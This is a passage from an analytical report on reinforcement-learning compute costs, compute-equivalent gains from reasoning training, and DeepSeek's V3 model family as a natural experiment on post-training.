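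### Why the cheap phase had to end

RL compute was a bargain for o1 and o3 because developers started from so little. If RL compute is a share s of pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10s) ÷ (1 + s)

If the slope holds, each increase adds about 15 points to the score, but the cost of the increases varies enormously. The last column of the table gives the point at which the savings from shorter answers cover the cost of the increase, using Ord's figure of a third of the tokens for the same score. This assumes that a FLOP costs the same in training and in use.

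| RL share of pretraining before the increase | Total training compute after a tenfold RL increase | Inference spending needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 0.13 times the earlier training cost |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 1.2 times the earlier training cost |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 6.8 times the earlier training cost |

At 1%, almost any widely used model saves enough through shorter answers to cover the cost of the extra training. At 100%, a company has to spend nearly seven times the model's original training cost on running it before those savings cover the increase. A developer may still accept that expense to get the higher score. The real costs are also somewhat higher than the FLOP shares suggest, because chips run less efficiently during reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's GPU-hours for R1 showed.

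In May 2025 Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs by 2026. o3 had ten times o1's RL compute and came out four months later. At one tenfold increase every three to five months, a developer whose RL compute was 1% of its pretraining compute would reach 100% in six to ten months. Once it caught up, RL compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about four times a year.

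At 15 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, a benchmark score in the middle of its range rises 45 points a year if compute grows tenfold every four months, and 9 points a year if it grows fourfold a year. Epoch said scores might keep rising quickly despite slower compute growth, if better data and algorithms had caused most of the earlier gains. It also gave reasons progress might slow sooner, such as a shortage of suitable problems and the compute that developers use on experiments before the final run.

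xAI may have reached that point within two months. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart of pretraining and RL compute for successive Grok models, and Ord reads it as suggesting that RL compute had reached the level of pretraining. According to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said that it had used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If pretraining stayed the same size, the RL share rose from 10% to 100% and the total rose 1.8 times.

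*Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that training Grok 4 took over ten times as much computing as training the previous version. With RL compute up tenfold and equal to pretraining compute, pretraining would also have had to grow more than tenfold, so the report probably refers to RL compute alone. The same article says that xAI had not published a description of how it built the model. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* mentions changes to software and algorithms that made training six times as compute-efficient. Epoch had this kind of improvement in mind in its reply to Ord, and if all of it applied to reinforcement learning, it would be worth about as much as another 12 points of RL scaling.

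Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, xAI used over 800 times as many GPU-hours for it as DeepSeek did for R1. But Epoch assumed an increase over Grok 3 to get its total, so the estimate does not independently confirm the chart.

The other leading companies have disclosed less. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite matched their pretraining compute with RL compute but were probably close. In the October version of his analysis, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he expected one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, and in the November version he allowed for a 10-fold or 100-fold increase. By his estimate, developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total training cost. Another increase of that size would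 multiply the total by about a million, which for a model like Grok 4 would take five years of the world's electricity.

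## Reasoning gains measured in equivalent pretraining compute

A point on GPQA Diamond is not comparable to a point on an AIME test, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning helped more on one benchmark than the other, or more than earlier inventions did. Pretraining compute can serve as a common unit. If GPT-4o would have needed ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a benchmark, then o1's reasoning training and longer answers together gave a compute-equivalent gain of ten on that benchmark.

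### From a score back to compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the measure for improvements that developers make after pretraining. C is the compute used to pretrain the improved model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

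Usually nobody has trained a non-reasoning model with enough pretraining compute to match the reasoning model's score, so that amount of compute, C′, has to be estimated from a fitted curve. In their August 2025 analysis, Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Arden Berg collected scores and compute estimates for one developer's models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. They read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the compute of that model's non-reasoning counterpart.

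Suppose guessing earns nothing on some benchmark, a perfect score is possible, and the fitted curve is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(25 − x))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute. A base model with 10²⁵ FLOP then scores 50%. Turning the formula round gives the compute for any other score:

x = 25 + ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

| Reasoning model's score | Equivalent pretraining compute (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
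|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |
| 70% | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 7 |
| 80% | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| 90% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 160 |
| 95% | 8.8 × 10²⁷ | 880 |
| 99% | 3.9 × 10²⁹ | 39,000 |

Raising the score from 60% to 70% multiplies the gain by less than three, while raising it from 95% to 99% multiplies it by 45. Measurement errors also have a larger effect at high scores. An error of two points either way puts the gain between 5.7 and 8.8 at 70%, but between 390 and 3,000 at 95%. If faulty questions limit the highest achievable score to 95%, the curve never reaches 95% and the gain there is undefined.

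A similar problem occurs at the bottom of the curve, where extra pretraining hardly raises the score, so even a small improvement is equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high equivalent-compute value may only mean that pretraining barely improves scores on that benchmark.

### About ten times, with a wide range

Ho and Berg estimate that going from GPT-4o to o1 at high effort raised GPQA Diamond scores as much as using about 9 times the pretraining compute would have. They made the same estimate for MATH Level 5 and Mock AIME, for other OpenAI reasoning models, and for the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimates range from 1 to 100 times, centered around 10. They think the gain from reasoning is plausibly bigger, at least on these benchmarks, than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

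The analysis could not extend much further because the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few models with known compute for a good curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Epoch had no compute estimates for Gemini.

The straight-line slopes that Epoch fitted across many developers' models give larger answers. On a line with slope b, the gain is 10^(points gained ÷ b):

| Pair | Benchmark | Points gained | Slope | Implied gain |
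|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | GPQA Diamond | 27 | 12 | about 170 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, longest answers | GPQA Diamond | 24 | 12 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, longest answers | MATH Level 5 | 34 | 17 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | GPQA Diamond | 12 | 12 | 10 |

Most of the difference between 9 and 170 comes from the slope. If nine times the compute is worth 27 points, scores in the GPT family must rise by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in compute, more than twice the slope of 12. The first row also uses OpenAI's launch scores, while Ho and Berg used Epoch's own tests and a later version of GPT-4o, but that can't explain such a large difference.

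A likely reason is that Ho and Berg left out progress in pretraining methods, which they say risks underestimating the gain from reasoning. OpenAI's newer models generally had more compute than its older ones, but also better data and training methods. Fitting a curve to compute alone attributes the whole improvement to compute, so the curve is too steep and C′ is too small.

A line through all developers' models can instead be too flat, because old, large models such as GPT-4 score below newer, smaller ones. But the slope between Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, which Meta trained with much the same methods, is also only about 9 on GPQA Diamond. This is a single pair, and a few points of noise would change the slope a lot, but it suggests that the figure of 9 for o1 is too low.

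### Other weaknesses

The gain includes the effect of longer answers, so each estimate applies only to one effort setting. Ho and Berg found that versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to have larger gains.

The pairing of models is also a guess. The least certain OpenAI pair is GPT-4o and o3, since OpenAI may have built o3 on the later GPT-4.1. The Claude pair is a guess too. The base model's compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed it for GPT-4o. If the estimate for GPT-4o were twice the true value and the curve stayed the same, the calculated gain would be half the true gain.

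The curves are based on few models, and some of those models may have seen the test questions in training. Ho and Berg call their estimates "highly uncertain", though they think the evidence for a very large improvement is fairly strong.

Some of the pretraining runs that the method implies could not be carried out. Davidson and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the best number of training tokens is about twice the square root of the FLOP, so a 100-fold gain in equivalent compute would require ten times as much text. In the round-number example, matching a score of 99% would take about 1,250 trillion tokens, 80 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Ho and Berg acknowledge that there isn't enough text for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Developers could generate artificial text, but scores would then probably rise differently with compute. Very large gains are therefore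 best read as a sign that pretraining alone could not have reached the score.

Combining many benchmarks partly avoids the problem near the ceiling, because harder tests can still separate models that all do well on easier ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks, with an S-shaped curve for each benchmark. On this scale GPT-4o is at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and o1 at high effort at 2.28. OpenAI probably pretrained GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, with much more compute than GPT-4o. If it used ten times as much, the 0.32-unit gap between them corresponds to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and o1's 0.51-unit lead over GPT-4o corresponds to an increase of about 40 times. On the same assumption, the 0.25-unit gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a large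 thinking budget (2.22) corresponds to an increase of about 6 times.

Both values fall within Ho and Berg's range. The check shares a weakness with their estimate, because GPT-4.5 presumably also benefited from newer methods. It also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is a particularly poor assumption for reasoning models because their gains vary so much from task to task.

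### Which benchmarks improved

Ho and Berg compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on every benchmark in Epoch's collection that had scores for both. On about 10% of these benchmarks, the reasoning models did essentially no better. On most of the rest, they scored more than five points higher. At GPQA Diamond's slope, a five-point gain is equivalent to 2.6 times as much pretraining compute.

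Mock AIME had some of the largest gains, because ordinary models were improving slowly on it and reasoning models scored far above that trend. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain was four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did barely better than ordinary models on GeoBench, where the model estimates the latitude and longitude of a photograph, and on Lech Mazur's creative fiction benchmark. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and text editing from GPT-4o to o1-preview. On tasks like these, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1, and it falls below 1 if the reasoning model does worse than the ordinary one.

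Ho and Berg's main explanation is that a program can check answers in mathematics but cannot reliably grade a story. They add that GeoBench may depend on how well a model understands images, and that developers have put less effort into it than into mathematics. They give two counterexamples. Reasoning models do notably better on VPCT, another benchmark that uses images. On AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers, o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all beat GPT-4.5, despite its reputation for good writing.

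GeoBench is a problem for this explanation, because a program can grade a guess by its distance from the right place, yet the benchmark showed no gain. The evidence fits better if scores improve when developers train on similar tasks, and automatic grading mainly makes that training easier. Some support comes from differences between companies' models. Google's Gemini models do better on GeoBench than their general ability predicts, while several Claude models do worse. Claude models beat the prediction on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software bugs. Ho and colleagues regard this pattern as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things.

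Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares trends on four measures of ability. On three, which lean heavily on mathematics and programming, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. The fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The results are easy to check, but Epoch thinks developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such a restricted setting. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

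The finding that 90% of benchmarks improved probably overstates how widely reasoning helps. Most benchmarks consist of closed questions that are easy to grade, and Ho and Berg point out that reasoning models do best on these tasks.

### Earlier post-training methods in the same unit

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues used published results to apply the measure to the techniques that developers were then using to improve finished models. For each technique, they looked in the original paper for a small model with the technique that outscored a larger model without it. The ratio of the two models' compute is a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with about 6.7 billion parameters fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20.

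| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Inference compute, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | the same |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
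| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | the same |
| Training on human instructions and preferences | over 3,900 for following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | the same |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, so a gain of 10 for reasoning models is not unusual. But reasoning training helps on more tasks. It raised scores on about nine in ten of Epoch's paired benchmarks, while Toolformer's tools did not improve translation and training on human instructions left scores on many language tests unchanged.

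The gains in the table are probably overestimates. Davidson and colleagues usually kept the highest value they found for each benchmark, and researchers who invent a technique tend to test it where it works well. The choice of models and tests matters a lot for step-by-step reasoning, the technique closest to what reasoning models do. Its estimate of 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training text for its size. That makes extra compute look less useful than it is and so inflates the gain. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a set of Anthropic models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05. This second set of tests included fewer mathematical and symbolic tasks than the first.

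A log-linear fit to MATH benchmark scores gave a compute-equivalent gain of 1,700 for Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning PaLM on scientific text. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the gain to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues called some of these values implausibly high and took them as a sign that scores do not grow log-linearly. Ho and Berg's S-shaped curve is a better choice, but where it flattens, small differences in score still produce large differences in the estimated gain.

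Gains from different techniques probably do not multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when a developer applies several to the same task, but they lacked the data to test this. GPT-4o already had instruction training when OpenAI compared it with o1, so the gain of 9 is only what reasoning added. A model with only pretraining might have gained more.

### Estimates since 2025

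No newer estimate of this kind for reasoning models seems to exist. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work on the subject with entries up to September 2026, includes Ho and Berg's analysis but no update to it. In February 2026 Ho, writing for Epoch AI, still gave the figure of about 10 and said that developers had published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out how fast such gains were growing.

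More recent work estimates a yearly rate for all improvements combined. Ho's best guess is that better data and methods, including post-training, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At that rate, the gain from the first reasoning models equals about a year of ordinary progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a research institute that studies AI risk, gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the least compute that any developer had needed to reach each level of ability. Many of the later models in that period had reasoning training, so this rate includes gains from reasoning, which the method cannot separate from other improvements.

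A single compute-equivalent factor may not apply to larger models. Suppose that ordinary models gain 12 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, reasoning models gain 18, and the reasoning model is 10 points ahead at 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-equivalent gain there is 10^(10/12), or about 7. At 10²⁵ FLOP the lead is 16 points and the gain is about 22. The result also depends on the definition, because Davidson and colleagues note that the gain could equally mean the compute a developer saves by training a smaller improved model to match the ordinary one. At 10²⁵ FLOP, that saving is a factor of 10^(16/18), or about 8.

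*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the chess study, presents evidence that the lines diverge. The more moves from human games a model had seen in pretraining, the faster its score on chess puzzles rose with RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics. On easy puzzles the strongest models improved more slowly, because they were already close to a perfect score. If models thousands of times larger behave the same way, the gain from reasoning will be larger for a bigger base model on a hard benchmark, and a figure measured on GPT-4o will be too low for its successors.

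## Successive releases built on one pretrained model

A compute-equivalent gain compares a reasoning model with the ordinary model it came from. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, that pairing is partly a guess, but DeepSeek has published enough to remove most of the guesswork. Between December 2024 and December 2025, it released a series of models that descend from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model of R1.

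Such a series is a natural experiment, a situation that happens to hold one factor constant although nobody arranged it for that purpose. Under the log-linear formula, the predicted difference between two models is

predicted gain = b × log₁₀(later model's pretraining compute ÷ earlier model's pretraining compute)

If both models start from the same base, the ratio of their pretraining compute is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the predicted gain is zero for any slope b. Any difference in scores must come from post-training, answer length or the test setup. The comparison can't show what a larger base model would have achieved, because no model in the series had one.

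### The DeepSeek-V3 family

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the ordinary chat model, V3. R1 followed a month later. DeepSeek then updated both models, releasing V3-0324 in March 2025 and R1-0528 in May. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists V3-0324 among the models with V3's architecture, along with a version that DeepSeek trained to write formal mathematical proofs. In August 2025, DeepSeek merged the two lines into V3.1, which lets the user turn thinking on or off. In December, it released V3.2 and an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, which writes longer answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next generation.

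DeepSeek measured all the scores in the table itself. A dash means that its tables have no figure.

| Release | What DeepSeek added | Stated compute for the addition | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (Dec 2024) | Ordinary post-training | 5,000 GPU-hours | 59.1% | 39.2% | – | 42.0% |
| R1 (Jan 2025) | Reasoning training | 147,000 GPU-hours | 71.5% | 79.8% | – | 49.2% |
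| V3-0324 (Mar 2025) | New post-training | – | 68.4% | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | New reasoning training | – | 81.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| V3.1, thinking off (Aug 2025) | Continued pretraining, new post-training | 839 billion tokens of pretraining | 74.9% | 66.3% | 49.8% | 66.0% |
| V3.1, thinking on | The same model | – | 80.1% | 93.1% | 88.4% | – |
| V3.2, thinking on (Dec 2025) | Continued pretraining, new attention method, more RL | 946 billion tokens; post-training over 10% of pretraining cost | 82.4% | – | 93.1% | 73.1% |
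| V3.2-Speciale (Dec 2025) | As V3.2, with RL on reasoning tasks only | – | 85.7% | – | 96.0% | – |

With thinking off, V3.1 scored 16 points higher on GPQA Diamond than V3 had eight months earlier. It also outscored R1, which was 12 points above V3. DeepSeek's post-training therefore produced large gains even without long reasoning, although some of these came from training on reasoning models' solutions.

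The ordinary models scored far below the reasoning models on the AIME. With the same parameters, V3.1 scored 49.8% on the 2025 problems with thinking off and 88.4% with thinking on. Turning thinking on added only five points on GPQA Diamond.

The pattern on SWE-bench Verified is different again. R1-0528 scored slightly below V3-0324, although it was far ahead in mathematics. The large jump came with V3.1, and in the model's card DeepSeek credits post-training for its better use of tools. By the time of V3.2, thinking hardly mattered on this benchmark, with 73.1% when it was on and 72.1% when it was off. (DeepSeek changed its testing software between V3 and V3-0324, so the apparent fall from R1 to R1-0528 may only reflect that change.)

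*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes where this ability came from. DeepSeek collected bug reports and their fixes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a model build working environments for running the tests. This gave 24,667 practice tasks. The company also had a model invent 4,417 tasks, such as planning a trip under a list of constraints, in 1,827 artificial environments. In one experiment, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned V3.2 using only these invented tasks, and the model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use. Reinforcement learning on only programming and search tasks did not improve those scores, so the gains depended on the training tasks, even with a fixed base model.

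Broad knowledge improved least. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, R1 scored 84.0%, R1-0528 85.0%, V3.1 with thinking on 84.8% and V3.2 85.0%. Over the same eleven months, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 11 points. Higher MMLU-Pro scores were possible, since Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 90.1%. DeepSeek's researchers say that V3.2 has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because its training used less compute, and they plan to increase pretraining compute in future models. They have no published compute figures for those closed models to compare with, but the flat MMLU-Pro scores are what one would expect if post-training adds little knowledge.

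### How much the added pretraining could explain

Pretraining compute varied slightly across the releases. To make V3.1, DeepSeek trained the original V3 base model further on long documents so that it could handle longer texts, using 630 billion tokens in one phase and 209 billion in another. To make V3.2, it took the base model of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, and changed how attention works. A small added component picks 2,048 earlier positions for each new token, and the main network attends only to those. DeepSeek trained that component on 2.1 billion tokens, then the whole model on another 943.7 billion.

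Together these stages come to about 1.8 trillion tokens, 12% of the original 14.8 trillion. With the GPQA Diamond slope of 12 points for each tenfold increase, the predicted gain is

12 × log₁₀(1.12) ≈ 0.6 points

Counting tokens may understate the compute, because attention takes more work per token in long documents. GPU-hours give a rough check. In 2024, DeepSeek used 119,000 GPU-hours to extend the length of text that V3 could handle. According to the V3.1 card, the two phases of this training for V3.1 used 10 and 3.3 times as many tokens as those for V3, which implies that V3's phases had about 126 billion tokens in total. That is about 940,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, five times the rate of V3's main pretraining run. At this rate, 1.8 trillion tokens would take 1.7 million GPU-hours, or 63% of what V3's pretraining took, and the trend line predicts a gain of 2.6 points.

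The true figure could be higher or lower, since V3.2 trained on longer sequences but with less attention computation per token. Even if the added pretraining had doubled the compute, the line would predict a gain of only 3.6 points, compared with the measured gain of 23 from V3 to V3.2.

DeepSeek also ran a nearly controlled test. In September 2025 it released V3.2-Exp, which had the new attention method and the extra 946 billion tokens but the same post-training strategy as V3.1-Terminus. The two models performed similarly on DeepSeek's benchmarks and had closely matched ratings on ChatbotArena, where people compare answers from two models. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek designed the change to save compute while keeping scores equal. Even so, 6% more pretraining tokens did not noticeably raise scores on standard tests.

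DeepSeek attributes V3.2's gains to more RL compute and says that scores rose consistently as it extended the training. It puts post-training at over 10% of pretraining cost. If that refers to V3's 2.66 million GPU-hours, post-training took more than 266,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice R1's total. However, DeepSeek also used better practice tasks and a more stable algorithm, and it does not separate their effects from that of the added compute.

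### Changing the base model instead

V3 had replaced an older base model, DeepSeek-V2, so the same family also shows the effect of a new base model. V2, released in May 2024, had 21 billion active parameters compared with V3's 37 billion, and V3 took roughly three times as much pretraining compute.

| Step | Pretraining compute | Gain predicted on GPQA Diamond | Gain DeepSeek measured |
|---|---|---|---|
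| V2 to V3 (new base) | about 3 times | 6 points | 24 points |
| V3 to R1 | unchanged | 0 points | 12 points |
| V3 to V3.2 | 1.1 to 1.6 times | 0.6 to 2.6 points | 23 points |

A year of changes on top of one base model therefore raised the GPQA Diamond score about as much as replacing V2 with V3 did. Pretraining compute could explain about a quarter of the gain from V2 to V3 and between 3% and 11% of the gain from V3 to V3.2. The score rose by 47 points from V2 to V3.2, of which the line accounts for 7 to 9.

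The 24-point gain from V2 to V3 is uncertain because Epoch AI measured V2 at 42%, while DeepSeek lists 35.3%. DeepSeek had also improved V2 by September 2024. The updated version, V2.5, has the same number of parameters and scored 41.3% in DeepSeek's tests, so the gain from V2.5 to V3 is 18 points. Better post-training explains some of those 18 points, because V3 was trained on reasoning data that V2.5 lacked.

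Comparing the models before any post-training removes that problem. On MATH, the V2 base model scored 43.4% and the V3 base model scored 61.6%. On MMLU-Pro, they scored 51.4% and 64.4%. DeepSeek credits the improvement to a better architecture, a larger model, more training tokens and better data. Of these, only model size and token count enter the compute formula.

Meta used more than ten times as much pretraining compute for Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek did for V3. Yet in DeepSeek's tests, the V3 base model beat the Llama base model by 13 points on MATH and 12 on MMLU-Pro. Llama was marginally better at predicting ordinary text, and the two did about equally well on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. DeepSeek had an interest in V3 doing well, but it ran all the base models in the same software with the same settings. When models come from different developers, then, the quality of pretraining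 can outweigh a tenfold difference in compute, at least on mathematics and academic questions.

A new base model may also increase the gains from later reinforcement learning, as the chess study suggested. Comparing DeepSeek's releases can't isolate this effect, because R1 and V3.2 were both built on V3's base model. Some of the 23-point gain from V3 to V3.2 may have been possible only because that base was strong.

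### What else changed between releases

**Learning from other models.** V3 is a poor baseline for R1 because DeepSeek made it partly from an earlier reasoning model's output. To prepare V3's fine-tuning data, the company used an internal R1 model to write solutions in mathematics, programming and logic. According to Epoch AI, that model came from V2.5. DeepSeek tested the effect by fine-tuning V2.5 with and without such data:

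| V2.5 version | MATH (500 problems) | Average tokens | LiveCodeBench | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 74.6% | 769 | 31.1% | 718 |
| With reasoning data | 83.2% | 1,510 | 37.4% | 783 |

The reasoning data raised MATH scores by nearly nine points and doubled the length of answers. It raised LiveCodeBench scores by six points with hardly any extra length. V3 had therefore received some reasoning training before DeepSeek built R1, so the gap between their scores understates what reasoning training added.

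R1's gain can also be measured from the base model, which scored 15.6% on AIME 2024 at the start of R1-Zero's training, compared with V3's 39.2%. This makes the gain 64 points instead of 41. But a base model often writes answers in a poor format, so 15.6% probably understates what it could do, and the gain from reasoning training most likely lies between 41 and 64 points.

DeepSeek continued to train models on other models' solutions. For V3.2, it used reinforcement learning (RL) to make six specialist models from the same base model, each for a different area, such as mathematics or web search. It then trained the final model on the specialists' solutions and continued with RL. The specialists add no pretraining compute because they share V3.2's base, but they make the RL compute harder to count, since the total depends on whether the 10% figure includes their training.

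At launch, DeepSeek limited V3 to 8,192 tokens per benchmark question. A year later, V3.2 averaged about 7,000 tokens per GPQA Diamond question and 16,000 per AIME 2025 problem, so the two models' scores come from very different amounts of inference compute.

V3.2-Speciale shows the effect of answer length more directly. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a penalty for long answers, then reduced the penalty for Speciale. It also trained Speciale only on reasoning tasks and added training on mathematical proofs, so answer length may not explain all of the difference between the two models.

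| Benchmark | V3.2 | Speciale | Gain per tenfold increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% (21,000 tokens) | 30.6% (35,000 tokens) | about 25 points |
| IMOAnswerBench | 78.3% (27,000 tokens) | 84.5% (45,000 tokens) | about 28 points |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% (16,000 tokens) | 88.7% (27,000 tokens) | about 24 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% (7,000 tokens) | 85.7% (16,000 tokens) | about 9 points |

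Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from many subjects, and IMOAnswerBench of olympiad-style maths problems. On three of the tests, scores rose at close to the rate Ord estimated, 30 points for a tenfold increase in tokens. Longer answers alone could therefore account for most of Speciale's lead on those tests. The GPQA Diamond score rose much less, as it did between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

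A model's score may also rise because its training data included the test questions. V3-Base's pretraining data ends in July 2024, after the 2024 AIME but before the 2025 one, so it could include the 2024 problems but not the 2025 ones. DeepSeek collected more documents before V3.1, and those could include both sets.

From V3-0324 to V3.1 with thinking off, the score on AIME 2024 rose by 7 points while the score on AIME 2025 fell by 1.5. Memorising some 2024 problems would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since 7 points is only two problems out of 30. The reasoning models are less affected by memorisation. R1-0528 and V3.1 with thinking on each had 2024 and 2025 scores within five points of each other, which they could not have achieved mainly by remembering the 2024 answers.

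SWE-bench raises a similar concern because its problems come from bug reports on GitHub, where DeepSeek also collected practice tasks for V3.2. Training on similar bugs is a legitimate way to improve at fixing bugs, but any overlap with the test set would inflate the score.

### Other open models

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B is another well-documented shared base because outside researchers have added reasoning training to it. The s1 experiment did so without changing pretraining compute, and scores rose almost three times as much on AIME 2024 as on GPQA Diamond. V3 and R1 show the same pattern. However, the s1 model was trained on a Gemini model's solutions, so its gains also depend on compute that Google used.

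Comparing models from different companies helps to show how much the choice of base model matters. In DeepSeek's comparison, Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, 94.5% on AIME 2025 and 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored within about two points of it on all three. Kimi used more tokens per question, 12,000 against 7,000 on GPQA Diamond and 24,000 against 16,000 on AIME 2025. MiniMax M2, also a Chinese reasoning model, scored 77.7%, 78.3% and 69.4%. Two separately pretrained models can therefore reach nearly the same scores on these tests, while a third is 16 points behind Kimi in mathematics. DeepSeek compared only reasoning versions, so these figures don't measure how much Kimi K2 Thinking gained over Kimi K2.

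### Closed models

The companies behind the leading closed models rarely say which base model a release uses. Anthropic has confirmed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is one model in both of its thinking modes, but not that it shares a base with 3.5 Sonnet. xAI's chart comparing compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4 does not establish that they share a base. Outside observers have inferred that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, but Epoch AI thinks it very possible that o3 started from GPT-4.1 instead.

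Outsiders have several ways to guess. DeepSeek's family is a useful check on them, because there the answer is public.

- **Knowledge cut-off.** If two models know about events up to the same month, they may share pretraining data. A later cut-off is weaker evidence of a new base, because a developer can continue pretraining an old one on newer text. DeepSeek did this kind of continued training twice, though its aim was to handle longer documents.
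- **Price.** A lower price per token could mean a smaller base model. It could also mean cheaper computation on the same one. With its new attention method, V3.2 costs much less to run on long texts than V3.1, although both descend from V3.
- **Tokenizer.** This is the fixed list of word pieces into which a model splits text. Two models with different lists almost certainly had different pretraining. The same list proves little, since developers often keep one for several generations.
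- **Glitch tokens.** Some word pieces are on the list but hardly ever occur in the training text, and models react strangely to them. Models with the same tokenizer but different training data have different glitch tokens, so a close match suggests shared pretraining. Continued pretraining can blur the match.
- **Favourite words.** Related models tend to overuse the same words. A model that learned from another's answers may pick up the same habits, so this could reveal a teacher instead of a shared base.

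The evidence in the dispute over GPT-5 is of this sort. Based on a private experiment, one outsider suspects that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both build on a base model or pretraining data dating back to GPT-4o, with some newer text added, and that GPT-5.2 is something different. Others point to a Microsoft blog post that describes the GPT-5.2 series as built on a new architecture. A new architecture doesn't prove that a model was newly pretrained, because DeepSeek changed V3's attention method without pretraining a new model. DeepSeek's researchers even call V3.2-Exp a new base model, although they made it by continuing to train an old one.

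There is also an economic argument that OpenAI must replace its base models often. If a company spends $250 million a month on running a model and a new base would cut that by 40%, it would save $100 million a month, so a $200 million pretraining run would pay for itself in two months. The weak point is the assumption that only a new base can bring such savings. Better post-training can let a small existing model do the work of a larger one, and better chips make any model cheaper to run.

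Besides requiring more compute, a new base forces the developer to repeat the post-training, and the new model may do worse on tasks where the old one had been carefully tuned. DeepSeek kept V3's base for a year while competing models improved quickly, which shows that a company can postpone replacing its base and still make large gains on benchmarks. This is weak evidence of how often OpenAI, with far more money and users, would choose to replace its base.

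## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the size of later pretraining runs

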